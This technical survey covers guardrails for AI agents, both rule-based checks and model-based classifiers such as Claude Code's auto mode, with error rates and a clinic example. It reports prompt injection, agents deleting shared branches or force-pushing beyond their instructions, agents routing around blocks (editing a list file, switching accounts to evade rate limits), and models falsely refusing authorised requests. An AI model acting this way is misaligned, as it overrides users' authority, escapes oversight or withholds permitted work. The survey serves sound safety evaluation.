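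The researchers ran the search on 1,613 recorded blocks. Only 252 of these were due to argument values, the kind of problem that editing a call can fix, and the search found a permitted edit for 88 of them. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds. Of the 88 edits, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method.

The agents never received these edits, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same edit by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but the difference could reflect that more capable agents both find the edit and finish the task.

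A permitted call can also be the wrong one. If an agent tries to email a report to an unverified address, the nearest permitted call might send the report to a different, verified doctor. LeanGuard lets developers specify which edits preserve the user's intention, and the clinic should exclude any edit that changes the recipient or the patient.

### Turning a written policy into rules

An organisation's policy usually starts as a document, and someone has to translate it. LeanGuard's developers had a language model draft the rules and then corrected them by hand. *NOMOS* describes a compiler that automates more of the work in four steps:

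1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It chooses from a fixed list of conditions, such as whether the user has confirmed, and selects the tools that each rule should cover.
3. A program repairs or rejects defective proposals, then keeps those that a majority of five runs produced.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules with the sentences they came from, and logs every repair and rejection.

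The guardrail doesn't use a model to check the agent's actions, and each decision takes a few microseconds. But people still do much of the preparation. For three customer-service areas, they programmed 34 conditions and listed the arguments each one reads and the tools that can satisfy it. The compiler cannot enforce a clause unless someone has programmed a suitable condition.

The third step checks for rules that cannot work. A rule might block the tool needed to satisfy it, read an argument that the tool does not have, or require a step that no available tool can perform. This step also removes confirmation requirements from tools that only read data, so an agent can look up a flight without asking permission. Structural defects appeared in 29 of 79 proposals for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the shop's policy. After merging duplicates, the compiler kept 10 rules for the airline and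 5 for the shop.

To test how much the checks mattered, the researchers switched them all off for another batch of proposals. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for the shop could not work. A stronger commercial model also proposed defective rules, so a better model does not remove the need for checks.

A rule can pass these checks and still block legitimate work. NOMOS therefore replays the rules over recordings of the agent working without a guardrail. It flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to one of its tools in successful runs. During development, the replay exposed a rule that reversed the meaning of its clause. It flagged none of the final airline or shop rules.

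In τ²-bench tests of an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the compiled rules reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls for the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These figures come from a separate set of handwritten rules, unlike LeanGuard's zero. Under a looser reading of the policy, where a single "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, the starting rates were 36.8% and 13.6%, and the reduction is still large.

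The airline agent also completed more tasks, with the clearest gains when the same task had to succeed in two to four repeated attempts. It made only a third as many changes as before. The shop agent made nearly as many changes as before, and its small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

The same approach interfered far more with some harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. Several compiled rules let the agent act only on targets the user had named. In a messaging workspace, successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but success on harmless tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often involve following a link or messaging a channel the agent finds by reading, and the attacks work the same way. In banking, users name most recipients or have paid them before, so success on harmless tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

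The clinic would face this problem if a receptionist asked the agent to send a report to "the address in the referral letter". A rule that accepts only addresses in her request would block the email. The list of verified addresses works better here because it does not depend on where the agent found the address.

### How much of a policy fits into rules

Many policies contain clauses too vague for any program to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 61% contained no stated requirements, and another 24% contained only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the term.

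Rules can enforce most requirements when policies are specific. Hong and colleagues examined policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. They judged that rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements. Of those 93, they judged that 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing an argument with a database or asking for confirmation in a fixed form. The share that rules could enforce was lowest for the medical agent, at 34 of 57. A language model wrote that policy, so a real hospital's policy might give a different figure.

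The remaining requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and matters of common sense. Tool calls don't show, for example, whether a medical assistant stayed neutral. Mondl and colleagues likewise left out clauses requiring the agent to summarise health information instead of pasting full records, because checking them would mean judging the agent's text.

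Developers can sometimes replace a vague clause with a precise one. One rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Mondl and colleagues turned "retrieve only what's needed" into a limit of 50 results per query. Both versions are enforceable, but neither means quite the same as the original. A customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation, and an agent could still retrieve 50 results it does not need.

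Enforcing the clear requirements does not have to make an agent less useful. When Hong and colleagues added rules to agents built on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, success rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical agent. They suggest that explaining a block gives the agent a chance to correct an action that would otherwise have ended the task wrongly. The medical agent was also allowed to change records, unlike the agents in LeanGuard's read-only tests.

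### Rules that misstate the policy

A rule can work exactly as written and still block actions that the policy allows. One rule in *NOMOS* comes from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". It blocks all changes to the flights or cabin of such a booking, including an upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights, which another part of the policy allows. Writing rules by hand doesn't always prevent this mistake. The handwritten rules that the researchers used to measure violations also contained it, so they counted some legitimate upgrades as violations.

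Another compiled rule was too weak. The policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change. A user's request to send an email satisfied the rule, so it allowed an attacker's hotel booking into the calendar.

The compiler can also miss a clause. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Default deny would not prevent these violations, because the agent needs the tools involved for legitimate work and a permit already covers them.

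Better translation methods reduce such errors. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that works out what a policy should do from material that people have reviewed, then corrects the generated Cedar rules until they match. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, the system's rules were equivalent to that policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly. About one in nine of the system's policies still had a different meaning.

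Counting blocks does not show whether a translation of policy into rules is accurate. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of a medical-records agent that already had Hong and colleagues' rules in place. On 300 ordinary tasks, Mondl and colleagues' rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They interpret the extra blocks as better coverage of the policy, but a rule set that blocked every change would have blocked all 86. None of the tasks was designed to provoke a violation, and they did not measure how many tasks the agent could still complete.

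Some rules also rely on facts that the agent supplies. Mondl and colleagues' purpose-of-access rule checks whether the call contains the words "patient care". This stops an agent that openly declares another purpose, but an agent can write those words whatever its purpose. Facts from a database can mislead too. *NOMOS* warns that an attacker could send a bank customer an unsolicited payment and so appear in the transaction history as a known contact. The rules would then allow the agent to pay the attacker.

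### Actions with unknown effects

A guardrail can apply rules to an action only if it can tell what the action will do. That is easy for a tool that cancels one booking, but a shell command can run any program. AgentTrust, the guardrail with 170 rules, tries to expose disguised commands by rewriting them. LeanGuard is more cautious and blocks a call when it cannot fully determine the effect.

This happened 5,792 times in the DTap tests. General shell commands accounted for 2,728 of the blocks. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, which were blocked because they did not state a price. Other blocks involved tools that nobody had reviewed, or arguments that the reviewers had not anticipated. Many of these calls may have been harmless, but LeanGuard could not establish that.

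Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving agents narrow tools. If the clinic gives its agent a shell, the guardrail must either block most commands or rely on guesses about what they do. If the agent instead has a tool that sends one report to one address, the arguments contain nearly everything the rules need to check.

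## Guardrails built from models

A call's arguments show what the agent is about to do, but not always whether anyone asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, stored on one engineer's computer or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the shared branches, selected some with a name pattern and issued a command to delete them.

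A rule cannot determine whether the request covered those branches. A ban on deleting shared branches would have stopped this agent, but it would also stop an agent whose user had asked for that. The clinic would have the same problem if its manager told the agent to clear out old referral letters and the agent found some in a folder that all the doctors use. Interpreting her request without asking a person every time requires a model.

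Rules also work poorly when a policy depends on content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares Claude Code's built-in permission rules with the security instructions that developers write for it in a file called CLAUDE.md. The permission rules match things like commands, file paths and web domains, so they cannot express "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. By an automated count, the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the instructions, and labels from human annotators suggested a lower figure.

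### Scores and reasoned verdicts

A classifier reads a proposed call and outputs a number, such as the probability that the call breaks the policy. The guardrail blocks the call if the number passes a threshold, so the threshold sets the balance between mistaken blocks and missed violations. A reasoning model instead reads the policy and the call, writes out its analysis and ends with a verdict. This takes longer and costs more, but the model can apply a policy it never saw in training and explain its decision.

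*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a guardrail, JevAct, whose model, Kev, answers fixed questions, such as whether the user confirmed a cancellation. Kev gives each possible answer a probability without writing text, and JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed about 70% of tasks with Kev as the judge, and 67% to 72% with judges that generate text. Kev cost less than a fifth of a cent per task, compared with about two cents for the commercial models. For narrow questions like these, written reasoning may not be worth the extra cost.

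Judging whether someone has permission is a harder test. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence that authorised it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority delegated by a manager, and forbidden after the manager revokes it. The test had 80 permitted requests and 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard, a classifier for harmful content, allowed all the permitted requests but also 72 of the forbidden ones. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, got all 160 right.

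Reasoning is probably only part of the explanation. Qwen3Guard applies a fixed list of harmful topics, and a refund is not harmful content, no matter who requests it. Such a classifier would give the clinic little protection, because a lab report looks equally harmless whether it goes to the patient's cardiologist or to a stranger.

The host also cannot use a model's reasoned decision if it cannot parse the output. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to give findings and evidence with its decision, between 117 and 124 of the 160 responses contained no usable decision, and each of these responses caused the action to be blocked. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved this problem, but some of the recovered decisions were wrong.

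### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, is the most thoroughly documented guardrail of this kind. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. Some users turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting in March 2026 as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks.

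Interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode. Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation lists an exception for organisations that apply the company's HIPAA configuration. Their sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Claude Code runs tools that only read or search without consulting the classifier. It also follows rules the user has written for particular commands.
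2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change most files in its working folder without a check, because developers can review and reverse those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier.

Some users had written rules so broad that they would have left no actions for the third tier. For example, a rule that permits every Python command lets an agent run any program written in Python. Claude Code suspends such rules while auto mode is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

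The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In stage one, it answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, and is told to lean towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the same model reads the same material again in stage two and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions clear stage one, so Anthropic pays for reasoning on only a small share of them. Stage one has no numerical threshold, but the instruction to lean towards blocking has much the same effect as a low one.

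### What the classifier reads

Before the classifier judges an action, Claude Code removes everything the agent has written to the user and everything its tools have returned. The user's messages and the agent's tool calls remain.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved it, or that the branch definitely belonged to the user. Such claims can be wrong even when the agent isn't being deceptive. Without them, the classifier has to find the approval in the user's own words.

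Anthropic removes tool results mainly to guard against prompt injection. Suppose the agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and then tries to do so. The classifier doesn't need to see the file, because the user's request didn't call for sending passwords anywhere.

With this design, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs on its examples of agents exceeding their instructions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate. Showing it only the tool calls let the fewest of these actions through, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

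Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing context from sources that the agent's prose cannot influence. Claude Code now runs its own check for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also reads the CLAUDE.md file, so an instruction there such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier.

### Block rules, exceptions and intent

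The classifier works from written rules, but they are sentences for a model to interpret, unlike the Cedar or Lean rules that a program evaluates. In March, Anthropic supplied more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs
- crossing trust boundaries, such as running code from an unknown source
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

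The current list is much longer and more specific. It includes merging a code change that no person has approved and disabling a test that guards a security feature.

Under the rules, the classifier should judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the contents of the script. If the agent chains several commands, the whole chain counts as one action.

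Anthropic sets an order of precedence for rules that conflict. Hard denials, such as the rule against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user has said. Soft denials block actions unless an exception applies. Anthropic's default exceptions include installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. A user can also override a soft denial by describing the exact action the agent is about to take.

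Under that last condition, the classifier should block the deletion of the old branches, because the user gave only a goal, "clean up old branches", and named nothing to delete. If the user had asked the agent to delete two shared branches by name, the classifier could allow the same command. It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act.

An approval must be specific, and it normally covers only one action. A force push, for example, overwrites the shared history of a branch. Telling the agent "you can force-push" does not clear the block, because the user has not said which branch. Once the user has approved one force push, the next normally needs a new approval. A restriction stays in force until the user lifts it. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier keeps blocking pushes even if the agent decides that the reason for the restriction has passed.

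Anthropic also changes the default rules. The March defaults blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch, but the current ones allow it, so a team that relied on the block would now have to write its own rule.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on its own employees' work and on artificial cases before releasing the March figures. An action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

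| Test cases | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Mistaken blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed actions | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two receives only the actions that stage one has flagged, so it can release them but cannot add blocks. It can therefore only reduce mistaken blocks and increase missed dangerous actions. The trade still looks favourable in proportion, because stage two released about 95% of the harmless actions that stage one had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

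The 17% figure represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

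*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests written to leave some doubt about scope, such as asking the agent to deal with stale jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Of the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

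These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The rates suggest that the classifier is poor at identifying who owns what, which is unsurprising because it cannot see the tool results that would show ownership. It seemed more likely to stop a command that deleted many things than one that deleted a single item belonging to someone else, although differences between the tasks explain part of this pattern.

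Of the 115 actions missed in the test, 51 did not reach the classifier because they fell under a tier of Claude Code that allows edits inside the project without a check. In these cases, the agent could not find the usual program for deleting stored items, so it edited the file that listed them.

### The same command in two workspaces

Sometimes the text of a command does not contain the information a guardrail needs, however well the model reasons. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so in one workspace it removes only files that the next build will recreate, while in another it removes the source code and its history.

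Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's, so they tested the design rather than the product as sold.

Their own guardrail, Caper, runs the command before judging it. It takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in isolation with the network off, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that resulted in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

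In Wu and colleagues' own test setup, the same model without the report blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts and let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Better information reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing the threshold for blocking would have reduced one and increased the other.

A trial run works for changes to files, which Caper can undo. It would not work for the clinic's email, which nobody can recall.

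### Why most blocks can be mistaken

A guardrail that rarely blocks harmless actions can still be wrong in most of its blocks, because dangerous actions are rare. Take an invented example in which an agent makes 10,000 calls and 20 of them are dangerous. Suppose the guardrail has the error rates that Anthropic reported for both stages together:

- Of the 9,980 harmless calls, it blocks 0.4%, or about 40.
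- Of the 20 dangerous calls, it misses 17%, or about 3, and blocks the other 17.

The guardrail makes about 57 blocks, and 40 of them are mistaken, which is about 70%. In general, if a share d of calls is dangerous, and the guardrail blocks a share f of harmless calls and misses a share m of dangerous ones, then:

share of blocks that are mistaken = (1 − d)f / [(1 − d)f + d(1 − m)]

The result depends heavily on d, which few organisations know. If 200 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, only about 19% of the blocks would be mistaken. If 20 were dangerous and the guardrail used only stage one, it would block nearly 850 safe calls and about 19 dangerous ones, so 98% of its blocks would be mistaken.

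A guardrail may still be worth having even if 70% of its blocks are mistaken. Anthropic argues that a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry, since the agent receives the reason and often finds another way, while an action the guardrail misses can permanently destroy data. The greater danger is that developers may start approving blocked actions out of habit, because the ones they look into will usually be harmless. Auto mode was meant to solve this problem.

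### People and the classifier compared

Whether 17% is an acceptable miss rate depends on how well people do the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

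The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked all but 6 of the commands that testers refused, as well as 800 that testers had approved. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode stopped by itself.

Fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' performance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

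The experiment is good evidence that people who face a long series of prompts catch very little. It is weaker evidence about auto mode in normal use, for several reasons:

- The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval could cost them nothing.
- The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is an ambiguous request.
- The comparison counts only dangerous commands. A guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%.
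- The testers answered many routine prompts. Someone who sees one escalated action a day might read it much more carefully.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while announcing that it would become the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly prompting the user, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

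In sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In a separate test with artificial attacks, Apollo Research found that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for real use, and it has not updated its March figure for real overeager actions.

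### The case for limits outside the model

Even the companies that sell these guardrails advise against relying on them for absolute limits. Anthropic tells users who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's equivalent reviewer and do not expect systems of this class to provide deterministic guarantees. The argument behind this advice has four premises:

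1. Some actions are so harmful that an organisation wants them never to happen, whatever a user says.
2. A model can misjudge any particular call, and no amount of testing rules this out.
3. A program that applies a fixed rule to the same facts always gives the same verdict, and nothing said in the conversation can change it.
4. A program can recognise the forbidden action from facts available before it runs.

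If all four are true of an action, the limit on it belongs in a rule outside the model.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. It includes the measured error rates, and a model can also lose the instruction it is supposed to apply. When a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier rereads the conversation before each verdict to find that instruction. Long conversations eventually have to be shortened, and if the message is left out, the restriction disappears. Auto mode's hard denials also depend partly on the model. They override the user's wishes, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under them.

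Critics of rules would object that they miss context. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words. A rule can also match too much. A team's ban on all force pushes applies even when an engineer asks for one on a branch that only she uses. Some limits, such as a ban on committing secrets, may be impossible to express with the available rules.

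One response is to limit what the agent can access instead of how it phrases its commands. An agent without the password to a company's main database cannot delete the database, whatever command it writes. Because of auto mode's limits, Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Isolation also cannot remove access that the agent needs for its work. The clinic's agent, for example, has to read patients' records.

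The argument is convincing for limits that a program can check, such as the clinic's list of verified addresses or its ban on changing the access log. It doesn't show that rules should replace models elsewhere. When the manager asks the agent to clear out old letters, a rule can't determine what she meant, and the realistic alternative to a model is a person clicking through prompts.

### Combining rules and models

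A guardrail can combine rules with a model by letting fixed limits handle most actions and sending only the rest to the model. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to ask before crossing those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* keeps the same limits but has a separate agent, instead of a person, answer these requests.

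Of the 10,000 actions from internal use that Trębacz and colleagues report, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. These are again a company's figures for its own product, and a low refusal rate does not show that the approvals were correct. The reviewer also does not check actions inside the sandbox, so it cannot prevent harm there, such as the agent ruining files it has permission to edit.

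JevAct divides its checks by type of evidence. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, while Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. In one run of the airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 50% of tasks without JevAct, 57% with only Kev, 68% with only the code checks and 72% with both. There were only 50 tasks, so the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks. Most of the improvement seems to come from the code checks, which fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that simple checks can enforce a large share of customer-service policies.

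However, JevAct does not set hard limits, even where it uses code. It sends a flagged action back to the agent at most twice, then runs the agent's next proposal without checking it. This prevents a mistaken check from blocking the agent indefinitely, and may be a sensible way to complete more tasks. But a clinic that used this design for its address list would send a report to an unverified address if the agent kept proposing one.

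Adding a second model is a poor substitute for a rule. Jing and colleagues tried adding one on 1,215 requests whose correct answers came from programs that evaluate access rules. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of the 767 permitted ones. Requiring approval from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as well removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests. On policies like these, the programs neither approve forbidden requests nor block permitted ones.

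At the clinic, rules could first check the address and the patient's consent. A model could then judge whether the attachment is the one the receptionist asked for. It could block or escalate an email that the rules permit, but could not release one that they forbid. If the model made a mistake, a verified doctor might receive the wrong document, but no document would go to an unverified address.

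## How a deliberate block differs from a tool failure

A guardrail's refusal is only one reason an action might not run. The agent may never have attempted the action, and a refusal, a tool failure and a crashed guardrail can all produce the same error. A definition of a deliberate block therefore has to depend on what happened rather than on the wording of the error message.

### Four conditions for a deliberate block

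An action that did not run counts as a deliberate block if all four of these conditions hold:

1. A policy that covered the action was in force.
2. The component or person that refused had the authority to apply that policy.
3. That component or person judged this action under the policy and refused it.
4. The refusal is the reason the action did not run.

Each condition rules out something that can look like a block. An agent may cite a policy that doesn't exist. A web page may contain the sentence "agents must not email doctors", but the page has no authority over the clinic's agent. A guardrail may crash before it judges the email, and the host then fails closed, which stops the email. A guardrail may also run in a trial mode that records refusals but lets every call through.

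The component that blocks an action can belong to an organization other than the clinic. For example, the mail provider's access control can refuse an email under the provider's policy. A doctor who turns down an approval request also deliberately blocks the action. A useful record therefore names who refused and under which policy.

A refusal can be a deliberate block even if it is mistaken. An agent usually cannot tell a mistaken block from a correct one, so it should treat both the same way and leave any correction to someone with authority over the policy.

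When a guardrail deliberately blocks a call before the tool runs, the call has no effect, whereas a tool that fails may already have acted. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a test in which a host reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished its work.

### Two tests and where they mislead

One quick test is whether the call would succeed if the agent repeated it unchanged. An email that failed during a brief server outage would probably go through on the second attempt, but a guardrail that blocked an email to an unverified address would block it again.

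But some failures are permanent. If someone misspelled the mail server's name in the settings, every attempt will fail. Some blocks are also temporary, because staff may later verify the address or the patient may give consent. A guardrail that uses a model might even produce a different result for an identical call. Actually repeating the call is also risky, since resending an email after a timeout could send the report twice.

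The other test is whether the call would succeed without the rule. *AgentRx* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing failed agent runs from their records, uses a version of this test. Its "Guardrails Triggered" label requires an explicit sign of refusal and a plan that would be feasible and correct without the block. Its "System Failure" label requires a sign of a connection problem, such as a timeout or an unreachable server.

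This test fails when an action faces two obstacles. Suppose the address is unverified and the mail server is also down. The guardrail blocks the email before the host contacts the server, but lifting the rule would not get the email sent, so the test wrongly indicates that there was no block. The same problem arises when two rules each forbid an action, because lifting either one leaves the other in place.

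The test can also misclassify a malfunction as a deliberate block. If the guardrail crashes and the host fails closed, the host holds the email even though the guardrail never checked it against the clinic's policy. Lifting the rule about failing closed would still release the email.

For these reasons, the fourth condition depends on the actual sequence of events. In the case of the unverified address and the dead server, the host logged a refusal and no attempt to connect, so this was a deliberate block. A careful investigator would also note the dead server, because otherwise staff will verify the address and the email will still fail.

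*AgentRx* classifies why a task went wrong, which is slightly different from whether a block was deliberate. If the agent tried to email the wrong patient's report and the guardrail stopped it, the label "Guardrails Triggered" does not apply because the plan was already incorrect, even though the refusal was a deliberate block.

### Policy decisions and broken components

Two questions sort most cases: whether a policy decision stopped the action, and whether every component worked as designed.

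| | Every component worked as designed | Some component did not |
|---|---|---|
| **A policy decision stopped the action** | Correct block: the address is unverified, and the guardrail refuses the email | Mistaken block: staff verified the address, but the guardrail refuses the email anyway |
| **No policy decision stopped the action** | Neither a block nor a failure: the agent asks for a report that does not exist | Ordinary tool failure: the mail server is down. Crashed guardrail: the checking program stops before it reaches a verdict |

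"Components" here include rules and data as well as programs. A refusal caused by a mistranslated rule or an out-of-date address list is a mistaken block, and the faulty component is the rule or the list.

Mistaken blocks are harder to classify when the guardrail is built from a model, because its developers expect a certain rate of them. But the developers designed the guardrail to apply the policy, and each mistaken block misapplies it. A mistaken block is therefore both a deliberate block and a malfunction of the guardrail.

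The two questions do not distinguish a tool failure from a crashed guardrail. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which component broke. The difference matters because an engineer can restore the mail server without touching the guardrail, and because the policy had already allowed the email when the mail server failed, but not when the guardrail crashed.

In the remaining cases, nothing broke and no policy intervened, but hosts often report these as errors too. For example, an agent might make a call without a recipient, which it can correct by adding one.

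### Limits, credentials and unanswered requests

A rate limit is a deliberate block if someone set it as a policy. Suppose a mail provider accepts 100 messages an hour from each account and refuses the next one. That message does not go out because the provider is enforcing its limit, which it is entitled to do. The agent can comply by waiting for the next hour, but switching to a second account would evade the policy.

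When a server rejects messages because it has run out of capacity, that is a tool failure, but it can look identical to a deliberate block. Joshi notes that a model provider can return the same status code for overload, which calls for a wait of a few seconds, a short rate limit, which calls for about a minute, and a used-up quota, which calls for waiting until the quota resets.

An expired credential shows why a record should name the policy. When the mail provider refuses the agent's expired credential, that is a deliberate block under the provider's policy. *AgentRx* also counts a login demand as a guardrail, not a system failure. The clinic's own policy may allow the email, and to the clinic, somebody forgot to renew a password. But an administrator may have cancelled the credential to stop the agent. The agent sees the same error in both cases, so it should ask for a new credential rather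 than look for another one.

An unanswered approval request is not a refusal, because nobody has judged the action. Joshi argues that the host should tell the model that the call did not run and that nobody refused it, so the agent may ask again. Software easily confuses the two cases. When Joshi restarted a host with an open request, the program answered "cancel" as it shut down, and the model received this as a refusal.

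The answer changes if a written rule covers silence. A policy might count five minutes without a reply as a refusal, or forbid actions that need approval whenever nobody is present. The action then meets all four conditions, but the message should name the rule and not imply that a doctor reviewed the request and refused it.

### Refusals that look like failures

A read-only disk can be a deliberate block or a failure. An administrator might make a disk of old patient records read-only so that no one can change them. Linux can also switch a damaged disk to read-only automatically to prevent further damage. A program that tries to write to either disk gets the same error. Repeating the write fails on both disks, and making them writable might let it through on both, at some risk to the damaged one, so neither test distinguishes the block from the failure. Only the system's settings and logs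 show which it was.

A server can also disguise a refusal as a missing item. The HTTP standard, which governs how web clients and servers communicate, allows a server to answer "not found" to hide that something exists. GitHub, a site for sharing code, does this with private projects. This response meets all four conditions for a deliberate block, but the agent cannot tell. An investigator who follows *AgentRx* would also miss the block if the only evidence were the agent's records, which contain no explicit sign of refusal.

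At the clinic, an agent that gets "not found" for a restricted psychiatric record might report that the patient has no psychiatric history, and a doctor could act on that report.

### Refusals that no component made

Sometimes an agent reports that it lacks a permission it actually has. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models fail to carry out authorised requests. It used 135 pairs of scenarios, each pair with the same request but different authorisation, so the model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. Even when the prompt listed the permissions and labelled the source of each document, the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests.

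Siu and colleagues then audited 500 of these failures, drawn from the tests that gave the models some information about authorisation:

- In 22%, the model cited the material as sensitive, for example because it was personnel data.
- In 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when it was not.
- In 33%, it gave another reason, such as a file that it wrongly believed to be empty.
- The remaining 33% were too ambiguous to classify.

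Showing models the list of permissions as well as the source labels changed the reasons they gave for failing more than it changed how often they failed. With only the labels, models cited sensitivity in 27% of the audited failures and wrongly claimed that an authorisation was missing in 4%. With the list as well, the figures were 18% and 15%. Some models apparently misread the list.

These percentages are rough because a language model assigned the labels from only the first 200 to 250 characters of each response. In a related check on correct refusals, most of the ambiguous labels disappeared once the labelling model was given the full text, so the true shares of both excuses may be higher. Some failures also came from the test software, which returned "file not found" for files it did not simulate.

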